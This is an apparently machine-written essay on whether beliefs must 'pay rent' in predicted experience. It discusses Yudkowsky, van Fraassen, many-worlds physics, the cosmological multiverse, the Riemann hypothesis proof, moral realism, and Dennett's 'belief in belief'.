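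Yudkowsky uses this example in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) to show that such beliefs can matter. People deciding whether to pay for the launch may care whether the colonists will live happily or stop existing on the way, and they have to decide using a belief they can never check. Yudkowsky is sure that the ship would go on existing, but he needs to explain why this doesn't entitle people to believe in any invisible thing they like.

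### Three meanings of "unobservable"

Some things just haven't been observed yet, such as mountains on the far side of the Moon when Ayer used them as an example in 1936. A belief about such things predicts experiences in the ordinary way, though people may have to wait to test it.

Other things are *unobservable to us*, although somebody else could observe them. The colonists can see their own ship. Someone at Giza about 4,500 years ago could have seen who ordered the Sphinx, but the evidence may have been lost. The aftermath of a catastrophe that killed everyone would also be unobservable to us.

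A thing is *unobservable in principle* if no observer could detect it from anywhere. A particle that never interacts with anything would be an example.

Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, makes finer distinctions, such as between tests that people can never carry out and tests that the laws of physics allow but that are hopelessly impractical, like one that needs a galaxy-sized particle accelerator. He thinks the important line is between theories that some imaginable observation could contradict and theories that none could. The first kind might be true even if nobody can test them, but he says the second kind tell us nothing about the world. That conclusion seems hasty for the idle particle, because the being in Alexander's soft positivism, who can read the universe's logs, could look up whether the particle exists.

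### Believing what a tested law implies

Yudkowsky's solution is to test the general law and then accept what it implies. Physicists have checked the conservation of energy on a huge number of objects within reach, and the law also applies to objects that people on Earth can no longer see. If it is true, the ship does not vanish at the horizon. Someone who is 99.9% sure of the laws that imply this should be at least that sure the ship still exists. Yudkowsky calls this "belief in the implied invisible."

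He contrasts it with belief in the additional invisible, which no tested law supports. An example is someone on Earth deciding, for no reason, that the colonists have elected a queen called Margaret. The laws of physics do not imply that the colonists are thriving either, since their engines might fail. But people can estimate the chance of engine failure from what they know about engines, and they have no similar way to learn about Margaret.

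Yudkowsky considers telling people not to believe in additional unobservable things, then suggests that they should perhaps leave such things at their original probability. He admits that the rule can fail in theory, though he could not think of a case where it fails in practice. For example, someone might claim that undetectable demons will torture an unimaginably large number of people, somewhere out of reach, if you say the word "Niblick". Even a tiny probability of so much suffering might seem worth acting on.

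### Why simplicity counts laws and not objects

A rival theory agrees with known physics except that things vanish when they cross the horizon. It predicts everything people on Earth will ever see just as well, so every observation they make has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two theories. Anyone who prefers the ordinary theory needs another reason, usually that it is simpler. But the rival theory has fewer objects, because it leaves out the ship and everyone on board.

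In *Decoherence is Simple*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky argues that this is the wrong thing to count. He measures a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce its predictions, called its description length. In Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of prediction, a program that is L bits (0s and 1s) long has a prior probability of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the probability. Longer programs get lower probabilities because there are more possible programs of the same length, and all the probabilities together cannot exceed 1.

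Suppose the known laws take N bits to write, and the rule that things vanish when out of reach adds 20. The ratio of the two prior probabilities is:

2^(−(N + 20)) / 2^(−N) = 2^(−20) = 1/1,048,576

The odds against the vanishing rule are therefore about a million to one, whatever the value of N, because N cancels out. The 20-bit figure is only an illustration, and a low one. Computers usually store English text at eight bits per character, so the word "ship" alone takes 32 bits.

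Extra objects don't make a theory more complex if the same laws cover them. A program that describes how one hydrogen atom behaves needs more memory to simulate a trillion of them, but hardly any more code. Yudkowsky points out that people accept there are six hundred billion trillion atoms in a gram of hydrogen, and asks how much evidence they would want for a theory with that many separate laws.

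Yudkowsky also imagines a friend who has bought one of a million lottery tickets. The friend says that "I will win" is a simpler theory than "someone will win", because it mentions one person and one ticket instead of a million. But "I will win" is a million times less likely. Picking out one ticket from a million takes about 20 bits, the same as the vanishing rule in the example above. So Yudkowsky acknowledges that "count laws, not objects" is slightly too simple, because a theory also becomes less probable with each object it has to specify individually.

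Yudkowsky also argues from history that the known universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, so anyone who counted size against a theory would have been wrong each time. He says that people once used Occam's razor, the principle that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity, to argue against the existence of other galaxies. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* he admits that he remembers reading something like this but could not find a source. His argument doesn't depend on the anecdote, since astronomers did find other galaxies.

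### Whether simplicity depends on the language

The writer Robert Heinlein once said that the simplest explanation of anything is "The woman down the street is a witch; she did it." Yudkowsky answers that "witch" is a short word for a complicated idea, and that a program to simulate a witch would be very long. But a critic could design a programming language with a one-bit command for witches, or one in which objects vanish at the horizon unless the program specifies otherwise. In the second language, the ordinary theory would need the extra 20 bits, which would reverse the odds.

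Carroll illustrates this problem by comparing Einstein's general relativity with a version that adds the claim that gravity will become repulsive in the year 2100. Existing evidence supports both theories equally, and both are equally falsifiable, but no sensible scientist thinks them equally likely. Carroll modelled the example on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which means green before some future date and blue afterwards. People who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention a date to explain "green", just as English speakers do to explain "grue".

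Computer scientists have a partial answer, known as the invariance theorem. A program written in one general-purpose language can run in another by adding a translator of fixed length, so the choice of language can change a theory's description length by no more than the length of the translator. When a theory accounts for millions of bits of data, a translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters. But a few thousand is far more than 20, so the theorem cannot settle the case of the ship.

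One commenter on *Decoherence is Simple* objects that there is no reason, before seeing any evidence, to prefer simplicity to complexity. Yudkowsky's better defence is that researchers who write programs to predict new data from old have tried different definitions of simplicity and found that some work well. A person who measures simplicity in a language that has worked on other problems, without redesigning it for the present argument, has some reason to trust the result.

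This argument assumes that what has worked so far will go on working, and a speaker of the "grue" language could say the same, so it is not a proof. But everyone who expects gravity to attract in 2101 makes that assumption. Anyone who stops believing that the ship still exists because of the language problem should, to be consistent, give up that prediction too. The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of a million to one, but it gives little support to the idea that the ship is as likely to vanish as not.

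### Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks scientists can accept a theory without believing everything it implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that he calls a theory empirically adequate if its claims about observable things are true. In his view, science aims only for empirically adequate theories, and accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. Unlike the positivists, he thinks claims about unobservable things are meaningful and may be true, and that scientists are free to believe them but don't have to.

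Van Fraassen can still take a position on the ship, because he counts a thing as observable if people would see it without instruments when it was in front of them. The moons of Jupiter and the ship both qualify.

Yudkowsky's other example, the photon that flies off into the void, is different. Van Fraassen (2001) argues in *Constructive Empiricism Now* that nobody can observe light at all. He describes a box, built by the physicist Arthur Zajonc, that a beam of light crosses without striking the walls or anything inside. A person looking in sees only blackness until they use a lever to move an object into the beam, and then the object shines brightly. Van Fraassen concludes that people see lit things and not light, so they can accept everything physicists predict about illumination while remaining undecided about whether light exists, even light in the same room.

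Van Fraassen therefore treats distance and smallness differently. The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that it is only an accident that people can change where they are but not how big they are. The ship strengthens this objection, because once it has crossed the horizon, nobody on Earth can get close to it either.

Van Fraassen's main argument is that believing less is safer. He is right that "everything observable is as the theory describes" is at least as probable as "everything is as the theory describes". But this only justifies being somewhat less confident about photons, not having no opinion about them. Empirical adequacy also covers every observable thing in the past and future, including those that nobody will ever look at, so believing that a theory is empirically adequate already goes far beyond the evidence. In his draft chapter *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), John Norton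 traces the view to a complete scepticism about induction, the practice of drawing general conclusions from experience. Van Fraassen has written that he does not think there is such a thing as induction. Anyone who agreed would seem to have no grounds for expecting the next bowling ball to fall.

He also denies that a theory's simplicity is a sign of its truth, and calls it "surely absurd" to think a simple world more probable than a complicated one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2007 experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo that supports part of his case. Participants could explain a patient's symptoms by one disease or by a combination of two. Most chose the combination only when they learned that it was ten times as common as the single disease. People's preference for simple explanations can therefore mislead them, so it is better to spell out what each theory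 assumes than to rely on a feeling that one is more elegant.

### Rival theories that predict the same things

In *Building Intuitions On Non-Empirical Arguments In Science* (2019), Alexander argues that scientists often have to choose between theories that no test can tell apart. He compares palaeontology with the theory that Satan buried fake dinosaur bones to fool people. Satan would put the bones wherever palaeontologists expected to find them, so both theories predict the same fossils. If the lack of a test to distinguish them made the Satan theory unscientific, it would make palaeontology unscientific too.

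Alexander thinks people rightly reject the Satan theory because palaeontology is simpler, though he admits that he has no rigorous definition of simplicity. One way to measure it is by description length, the length of the shortest program that specifies a theory. A program for the Satan theory would be longer because it would have to include both Satan and the palaeontology he needed to know where to put the bones.

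The question of who built the Sphinx is closer. Most archaeologists think the pharaoh Khafre did, but a respectable minority favour Khufu. Alexander suggests that even if no more evidence is ever found, an Egyptologist could reasonably give Khafre an 80% chance, Khufu nearly all the rest, and builders from Atlantis one chance in a hundred million. By using probabilities like these, which are only illustrative, people can hold an opinion on an untestable question without claiming to have settled it.

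### Many-worlds quantum mechanics

The main equation of quantum mechanics allows an atom to be in a superposition, which is roughly a combination of two states at once. If the equation also applies to the instrument that measures the atom, the instrument is then in a superposition of two readings, and the physicist is in a superposition of having seen each one. Physicists only ever report one reading. The traditional explanation is that measurement makes the superposition collapse, leaving a single result. In the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, there is no collapse, and both results occur in branches of the world that in practice can no longer affect each other.

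Yudkowsky compares the collapse to the rule that ships vanish at the horizon, since both are extra laws that get rid of things nobody can see. He says that people who reject many-worlds because it contains too many worlds make a mathematical error by counting objects. Wallace (2025), in *The minimalism of many worlds*, similarly says that physicists can use quantum mechanics without committing themselves to the other worlds, but only in the sense that they can use general relativity without committing themselves to what lies beyond the horizon.

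Yudkowsky and Wallace are right that the number of worlds is not a good objection, but that doesn't show that many-worlds has the shorter program. Suppose physicists measure many identical atoms and get one result 90% of the time and the other 10%. The traditional theory includes the Born rule, which gives these probabilities. In many-worlds, both results occur every time, so it is less clear why anyone should expect the first with 90% confidence and not 50%. Yudkowsky mentions this question but does not answer it in the essay, and Wallace replies that probability is puzzling in every theory. If many-worlds needs an extra rule to get the right percentages, that rule also adds bits to its program. Neither writer spells out the two programs and counts their bits, so they have no figure comparable to the 20 bits for the ship.

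The rival theories may not predict exactly the same things. The physicist David Deutsch suggested in about 1980 that someone could simulate an observer inside a quantum computer, let the observer make a measurement, and then recombine the branches. If measurement causes a collapse, there should be no second branch left to recombine. Wallace says that this was science fiction at the time but is becoming less so. People may therefore be able to observe the other branches someday.

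### The cosmological multiverse

When cosmologists speak of a multiverse, they usually mean that far beyond the horizon there are regions of space where the constants of nature, such as the strength of electromagnetism, differ from those here. Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, protested that physicists were trying to exempt this idea from experimental testing, along with many-worlds and string theory, which describes particles and forces as tiny vibrating strings. They wanted supporters of any theory to name the evidence that would make them abandon it. They complained that the multiverse could explain whatever astronomers found, because every combination of constants would occur somewhere. They also pointed out that elegant theories have often been wrong, including Lord Kelvin's idea that atoms were vortices.

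Carroll replies that the multiverse can change what physicists expect to see in our own universe. His example is the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space. Before 1998, many physicists expected some undiscovered mechanism to make it exactly zero. But in 1987, Steven Weinberg argued that if the constant varied across a multiverse, people should expect a nonzero value close to the largest that observations then allowed. Galaxies could not form in regions where the constant was much larger, so nobody would be there to measure it. In 1998, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe was accelerating, and a small positive constant is the simplest explanation.

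An example with invented numbers shows how much this should have changed people's minds. Suppose that in 1997 a physicist gave a 60% probability to a mechanism that made the constant zero, 20% to a mechanism that made it small but not zero, and 20% to a multiverse. Suppose also that the probabilities of the 1998 result under these theories were 0, 0.2 and 0.4, respectively. The physicist should then have raised the probability of the multiverse from 20% to about 67%. Most of that rise comes from ruling out zero, which alone would have raised it to 50%. The rest comes from assuming that the result was twice as likely under the multiverse as under the other remaining theory. Carroll accepts that cosmologists do not yet have an agreed way to calculate probabilities in an infinite multiverse, so a figure like 0.4 is hard to defend. Ellis and Silk add that other theories can also explain why the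 constant is not huge.

Carroll also argues that the multiverse seems to follow from string theory together with inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, so physicists did not simply invent it. That would make it an implied invisible, like the ship. But people are confident about the ship because the laws that imply it have passed a great many tests. String theory has not, so it gives much weaker support for believing in the multiverse.

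The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that string theory deserves some confidence anyway. In his view, a theory becomes more probable if physicists have looked hard for alternatives and found none, if it unexpectedly explains things it was not designed to explain, and if earlier theories in the same field with similar support went on to pass their tests. Ellis and Silk answer that physicists may not have found the alternatives yet. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, replies that these arguments raise the theory's probability but don't remove the need to test it.

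That is a fair answer to the charge of abandoning experiments, but it doesn't settle how much the probability should rise. A failed search for alternatives is good evidence only if the searchers would probably have found one. For two centuries, physicists had no theory of gravity that could compete with Newton's, and then Einstein produced one. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) notes that Dawid's approach needs at least two of the three arguments to give a theory significant support. Carroll thinks it quite possible that a century from now, physicists will know much more about gravity and the early universe and still give the multiverse a probability between 20% and 80%.

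## Testing mathematical and moral beliefs

The colony ship's crew can still see the ship after it crosses the horizon, but nobody could see the number seven from anywhere, because numbers have no location and cause nothing to happen. Yet people depend on arithmetic whenever they check their change, so a test would be flawed if applying it meant discarding arithmetic.

### Evidence for arithmetic

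Ayer exempted mathematics from his criterion of meaning because he thought it was analytic. In *Language, Truth and Logic* he argues that a sum is true because of what its symbols mean, and gives no information about the world. He imagines someone who counts what they took to be five pairs of objects and gets nine. They would decide that they had miscounted, that an object had disappeared, or that two had merged, rather than that twice five is sometimes nine. Mathematics can still surprise people, because they can't see at once everything that its definitions imply. Ayer's example is 91 × 79 = 7,189, which most people have to work out.

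Yudkowsky applies the test to arithmetic too. In *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3* (2007), he replies to a reader who couldn't conceive of a situation that would make 2 + 2 = 4 false and thought his belief in it might therefore be unconditional. Yudkowsky can't conceive of one either, but he can describe a situation that would convince him that 2 + 2 = 3. One morning he puts two earplugs beside two others and sees three, though none has appeared or vanished. He also gets three when he pictures the sum in his head, and his calculator shows three. He would be very confused, but he would suspect that he had remembered the answer wrongly as four. He concludes that "unconditional facts are not the same as unconditional beliefs".

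Someone whose sense of arithmetic had changed that much might not be able to trust any of their reasoning, including their inference from the earplugs to the new sum. But the example does show that people learned arithmetic from evidence. This is compatible with Ayer's view, since he was explaining what makes a sum true and Yudkowsky was explaining what makes a person believe it. A person who works out 91 × 79 on paper may be 95% sure of the answer, and should become surer if a calculator shows the same number. The usual rules of probability can't represent this common kind of doubt, because they give every mathematical truth a probability of 1.

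### What arithmetic leads people to expect

In *Logical Pinpointing* (2012), Yudkowsky tries to explain what a sum is about. He imagines someone describing numbers to a logician who has never heard of them. The person says that 0 is a number and that every number has a successor. The logician pictures two numbers that are each other's successors, so the person adds that 0 is not the successor of any number, and then that different numbers never have the same successor. The logician can still picture extra chains of numbers unconnected to 0. To exclude those, the person needs a rule that if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with that property also has it, then all numbers have it. Being on the chain that starts at 0 is such a property, so every number is on that chain.

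Yudkowsky concludes that mathematicians use axioms to specify which structure they are talking about. Apples in a bowl behave like numbers as long as none appears, vanishes or merges with another. Someone who believes this, and believes that 2 + 2 = 4, will expect to find four apples after putting in two and then two more. When two clouds collide and form one, this is a sign that clouds don't behave like numbers, not evidence against arithmetic. The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 therefore helps predict experiences when combined with beliefs about physical things, and it can do so for anything that fits the axioms.

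In "Accounting for Numbers", the economist Steven Landsburg objected that Yudkowsky uses the rule about properties to explain numbers but leaves sets unexplained. To know what the rule excludes, a person must already understand what "every property" covers, which amounts to understanding sets. This is a serious gap in a theory of what makes sums true, but it doesn't change how many apples anyone should expect.

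The theorem that there are infinitely many primes also predicts experiences. Someone who believes it expects a program that looks for a prime above a given number to find one and stop. Someone who thought there was a largest prime would expect a search above it to run for ever. Mathematicians have proved that, from any starting number above 1, the program will find a prime before it reaches twice that number, so the two predictions can be tested in a finite time.

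A few mathematical claims do fail the test, such as the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. Whether people add the hypothesis or its denial to those axioms, they can prove the same theorems about whole numbers, so they should have the same expectations about what any computer program will do. Set theorists have to argue for or against the hypothesis on other grounds.

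### Whether science requires numbers to exist

Quine rejected the distinction between analytic truths and others, and held that observations support mathematics along with the rest of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* presents the argument that philosophers credit to him and Hilary Putnam, though Putnam later rejected key parts of it. According to this argument, people should believe in all and only the things indispensable to their best scientific theories. Numbers and sets are indispensable to those theories, so the argument concludes that people should believe in them for the same reason they believe in electrons.

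Hartry Field denies that numbers are indispensable. A person can say that there are two apples in a bowl without mentioning a number, by saying that there is an apple in the bowl, a different apple in the bowl, and no others. If they describe two more apples on a plate in the same way, logic alone tells them what they will find when they put all the apples together, though arithmetic is faster. Field argues that mathematics is "conservative", meaning that adding it to a theory that doesn't mention numbers yields no new conclusions about physical things. He also rewrote a large part of Newton's theory of gravity without numbers. Nobody has done the same for all of modern physics. If somebody could, the belief that numbers exist would add no predictions about experience, although calculating with numbers would remain an excellent way to find out what other beliefs predict.

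Elliott Sober's objection to Quine doesn't depend on anyone finishing Field's project. He argues that evidence supports a hypothesis over its rivals, and all the serious rivals in science use the same core mathematics. The eclipse measurements of 1919 favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's, but they could not favour mathematics over an alternative. Penelope Maddy adds that scientists often use mathematics without believing everything it seems to imply. For example, they treat the sea as infinitely deep when they analyse waves, and nobody takes the success of the analysis as evidence that it is.

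Defenders of the argument now look for cases in which mathematics helps explain something. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years. A predator with a four-year cycle would meet 12-year cicadas every time they emerged, but 13-year cicadas only once in 52 years, because 13 is prime. Some biologists think this is why the cicadas evolved such cycles. This explanation uses a fact about primes, but the cicadas are evidence only about predators and evolution, since biologists with rival theories still agree that 4 does not divide 13.

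### The Riemann hypothesis before and after its proof

An unproved belief in pure mathematics can also predict experiences. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. He proposed that wherever the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood "trivial" cases, the real part of s is exactly ½. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value.

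Near a large number t, about one number in every ln t is prime. The logarithmic integral, li(x) = ∫₀ˣ dt/ln t, adds up those fractions to estimate P(x), the number of primes up to x. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if Riemann was right, then for every x of at least 2,657:

|P(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / (8π)

For ten billion, √x is 100,000 and ln x is about 23.03, so the limit is about 91,600. There are 455,052,511 primes up to ten billion, and the logarithmic integral is too high by about 3,100.

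| x | Primes up to x | Actual gap | Limit if the hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1,229 | 17 | 37 |
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 130 | 550 |
| 10⁸ | 5,761,455 | 754 | 7,329 |
| 10¹⁰ | 455,052,511 | 3,104 | 91,617 |

Before the proof, someone who believed the hypothesis expected every new count to stay within the limit and every new nontrivial zero to have a real part of ½. A single exception would have refuted it. But someone who thought the first exception lay beyond the reach of any computer expected the same results, so no table like this one could help decide between the two beliefs. Mathematicians had good reason to take that possibility seriously. The logarithmic integral is too high in every row and for every other number anyone has checked, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The first known case is near 10³¹⁶.

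A week before the proof, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) praised a project that had used more than 240,000 hours of processor time to formally check the zeros up to a height of 10⁸, but added that the result "was never in doubt". Ordinary calculations had already gone much further, so people learned little from the project about the zeros that they didn't already expect.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed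 that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs verified the proof.

None of the numbers in the table changed. But someone who was 95% sure of the hypothesis previously had to allow a 5% chance of an exception somewhere, and now has almost no reason to. Number theorists had also proved many results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". Huxiu's *黎曼猜想被证明之后* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, points out that these results no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

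Some of those results affect what people should expect from a computer. Alpöge also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis, which a test for primes published by Gary Miller in 1976 depends on. The test tries a number n against smaller numbers called bases. The generalised hypothesis implies that any n that isn't prime will fail for some base no larger than 2(ln n)², which means trying about 950,000 bases for a 300-digit number. Until November, a programmer who relied on this limit had to allow for the possibility that a non-prime would pass. Few programmers will do anything differently, because they already had other methods that gave certainty.

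Believing the hypothesis was also different from believing that someone would soon prove it. Just a week before the proof, forecasters had expected one in 2035, according to a post by Yudkowsky quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The proof hasn't yet given people much understanding. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Even if Ayer was right that mathematical truths follow from definitions, people currently believe this one because of what they saw on their screens.

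### Harman's cat and Sturgeon's reply

Nobody has a program for checking whether an act is wrong. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman compares two observers. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, which makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Another person turns a corner, sees some children set fire to a cat, and thinks, "That's wrong." The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a real proton. Harman says we can explain the other person's thought by the fire and their upbringing, without assuming that the act really is wrong. He does not have the same doubt about mathematics, because physicists use it to explain what they observe.

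If Harman is right, moral beliefs don't pay rent. Someone brought up to hate cruelty will think "That's wrong" when they see someone burning a cat, whether or not there are any moral facts, so the thought is not evidence for such facts.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied that moral facts often do explain things. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sturgeon, "Moral Explanations"*, a handout from a 2009 ethics course, sets out his test. If an assumption is irrelevant to why something happened, it would have happened even if the assumption had been false. If the children had not been acting wrongly, they would not have been burning a cat, and the observer would not have thought that they were acting wrongly. If American slavery had been less bad, it would have involved less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) includes another of his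 examples, Midshipman Woodworth. Woodworth was supposed to help rescue the Donner Party, settlers trapped by snow in California in the winter of 1846–47. A historian explained his failure by saying that he was "just no damned good".

Someone who had believed that about Woodworth beforehand would have expected him to let the settlers down, so beliefs about character can clearly predict experiences. But a sceptic can agree that Woodworth was idle and boastful, make the same prediction, and still deny that idleness is bad. Testing the moral part of the belief requires keeping everything else the same and asking what would be different if the act weren't wrong. Sturgeon admits that moral facts fail this version of the test, but he replies that protons fail it too, since a physicist with badly mistaken theories would see the trail and think "proton" even if no proton were there.

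The two cases are less similar than Sturgeon suggests. A physicist who doubts that a proton made the trail can put the chamber in a magnetic field and see how the path bends. Nobody can suggest a similar test of whether the cruelty to the cat was wrong. Sturgeon's stronger answer is that being wrong consists in ordinary facts about an act, such as its pointless cruelty, so an act could not stop being wrong without changing in some other way. On his view, moral beliefs predict experiences because they are beliefs about those facts. But he and the sceptic may agree about all of those facts, and then no observation could settle which of them is right.

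### Enoch's argument from deliberation

David Enoch accepts that people can explain everything they observe without moral truths, but thinks a belief can be justified in another way. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), he models his argument on the one about numbers. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job near her sick father and a better-paid one abroad. She is trying to find out which job she has most reason to take, rather than predict which she will take. Enoch argues that her search makes sense only if there is a true answer to find. People can't give up deliberating any more than they can give up explaining things, so he concludes that they are justified in believing in truths about what they ought to do, just as they are in believing in electrons.

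Worsnip argues in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability* that the comparison is flawed. When people explain things, they have to infer that the best explanation is probably true, and this method leads them to believe in electrons. The woman choosing a job doesn't reason that because she is deliberating, there must be truths about reasons. Only philosophers reason that way, and they can do without it. So even if people are entitled to trust whatever methods they can't do without, that doesn't justify Enoch's conclusion.

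Another, simpler objection is that needing an assumption is not evidence that it is true. The woman may have to assume that she is free to take either job, but she would have to assume this even if physics had already determined her choice. Enoch could answer that nobody can prove that the world favours good explanations either. That is fair, but explanations commit people to predictions that can fail, and the assumption that there are truths about reasons does not. In *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Kelley tries to repair the argument by claiming that creatures like us need to believe in such truths to inquire successfully. Psychologists could probably study whether people who lack the belief inquire less well, but finding that they do would show that the belief is useful, not that it is true.

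### Emotivism, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser

Ayer thought that moral judgements were not beliefs, a view called emotivism. He wrote that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it, and expresses disapproval, as a tone of horror would. If emotivism is right, the test doesn't apply to moral judgements and gives no reason to discard them. The belief that a colleague disapproves of stealing still passes the test, because it predicts that the petty cash is less likely to disappear.

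The philosopher Peter Geach pointed out a difficulty for Ayer's theory. People can say "If stealing is wrong, then paying someone else to steal is wrong" without disapproving of stealing. If they also accept that stealing is wrong, they can infer that paying someone else to steal is wrong. But the inference is valid only if "stealing is wrong" means the same thing in both sentences, and in the first it expresses no disapproval. Later philosophers have proposed solutions, but these require much more complicated theories.

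Yudkowsky treats moral claims more like mathematical ones. In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI, summarises Yudkowsky's view as the claim that people use "good" to mean an enormous logical function that they cannot write down. This explains why it always seems possible to ask whether pleasure, or anything else with a short description, is really good. It also means that the answers don't depend on what anyone currently thinks, so a pill that made everybody enjoy murder would not make murder right, just as one that made everybody answer "five" to 2 + 2 would not change the sum.

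On this view, moral beliefs can pay rent somewhat as the Riemann hypothesis can while it is unproved. A woman who thinks that eating meat is wrong can expect to still think so after learning more about animals and hearing the best opposing arguments. If she changes her mind, that is evidence that she was mistaken. But mathematicians can write down their axioms and have a computer check each step. If the woman and her brother both think carefully and reach opposite conclusions about meat, nobody can tell whether one of them made an error or they were using different functions.

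Muehlhauser applies the rationalist taboo. He thinks some people say "Stealing is wrong" to express disgust, some to give an order and others to state a fact, so there is no single answer to whether moral judgements are beliefs. When people mean to state a fact, he asks them which one. The neuroscientist Sam Harris uses "better" to mean whatever tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures. Under that definition, the claim that a Northern European welfare state is better than religious totalitarianism pays rent, because it leads people to expect healthier and more contented citizens. The theologian William Lane Craig defines what people ought to do as what a just and loving God would approve of. Muehlhauser rejects such claims because he thinks there is no such God.

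This is a good way to find the testable part of a moral argument, but it may leave out the part people care about. Someone can agree that welfare states produce more well-being and still wonder whether to support one. If "ought" is a bedrock concept, as Chalmers suspects, no definition will remove that question. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even knowing, as a matter of fact, what one ought to do would not settle what to do. Muehlhauser accepts that stipulating a definition won't satisfy someone who wants to do the right thing but doesn't know what they mean by "right". He hoped researchers could work out what such people mean by studying the mental processes that lead them to ask, but admitted that nobody yet knew the details.

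## Telling whether a belief is held for its predictions or its social rewards

Ayer thought that people who call stealing wrong are expressing disapproval. People can use factual sentences in much the same way. A football fan who says "We're definitely going to win tonight" may be showing loyalty, and may refuse to bet on the result. The sentence makes a clear prediction, so it passes the rent test, but the fan may not expect what it predicts. Even when people do expect what they say, they may have come to expect it because their friends approve rather than because of the evidence.

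### The dragon in the garage

The astronomer Carl Sagan told a story about someone who claims to have a dragon in his garage. Visitors ask to see it, and he says it is invisible. They offer to listen for its breathing, but he says it makes no sound. They offer to measure the carbon dioxide in the air, but he says the dragon doesn't breathe. They offer to throw flour to show its outline, but he says flour passes through it.

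Sagan used the story of a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage to show how people protect a poor hypothesis from refutation. In *Belief in Belief* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that the man makes each excuse before anybody has done the test, so he must already know how it will come out. Somewhere in his mind he has an accurate picture of an ordinary garage, and he uses it to predict which results he will need to explain away.

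Telling the dragon's owner to ask what his belief predicts wouldn't help, since anyone can see that a person with a dragon should expect to find one. Yudkowsky takes his explanation from Daniel Dennett, who wrote in *Breaking the Spell* (2006) that people who find something hard to believe may find it much easier to believe that they ought to believe it. Dennett called this belief in belief. Yudkowsky's example is a sky that is both perfectly blue and perfectly green. It is hard to say what believing that would involve, but a person could easily think it virtuous to believe it. They couldn't admit that they only think they ought to believe it, because they would be confessing that they lack the supposed virtue.

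Yudkowsky thinks Dennett makes the process sound too deliberate. The owner doesn't have to tell himself that it would be good to believe in the dragon. He may just flinch from admitting that there is no dragon, because he would look foolish or would no longer be its discoverer. He expects an empty garage but makes excuses as if he thought he ought to believe in the dragon.

An excuse made in advance can be reasonable. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, to account for energy that seemed to go missing in radioactive decay. He feared that nobody would ever detect it, and he would have been right to warn that the instruments of the day could not. But the missing energy was a reason to propose the particle, and physicists later worked out what kind of experiment would reveal it and detected it in 1956. The dragon's owner cannot name any test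 he expects his dragon to pass, and asking him for one is fairer than counting his excuses.

### Beliefs as employees

In *Crony Beliefs* (2016), the writer Kevin Simler compares beliefs to employees to explain why people keep some that predict badly. He imagines Acme, a property company in a town where the council helps firms that hire its friends and relatives and harasses firms that don't. Acme hires the mayor's nephew, Robert, who can't do the job but is still worth his salary because the mayor leaves the company alone. A visitor would see Robert making spreadsheets and attending meetings like everyone else. To find out why he was there, the visitor would have to notice that the company forgives his mistakes and never threatens to fire him.

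People need most of their beliefs, such as those about which plants are poisonous, to get around in the world. Simler calls these merit beliefs. People keep crony beliefs because of the impression they make on others. Holding one may show loyalty, flatter a boss, or make someone look like an independent thinker. The social pressure can be slight. The economist Russ Roberts tells of a colleague who argued at a picnic that minimum wage laws can do harm, and saw the other picnickers edge away along the blanket. Someone who experiences this often enough may start to doubt the unpopular view.

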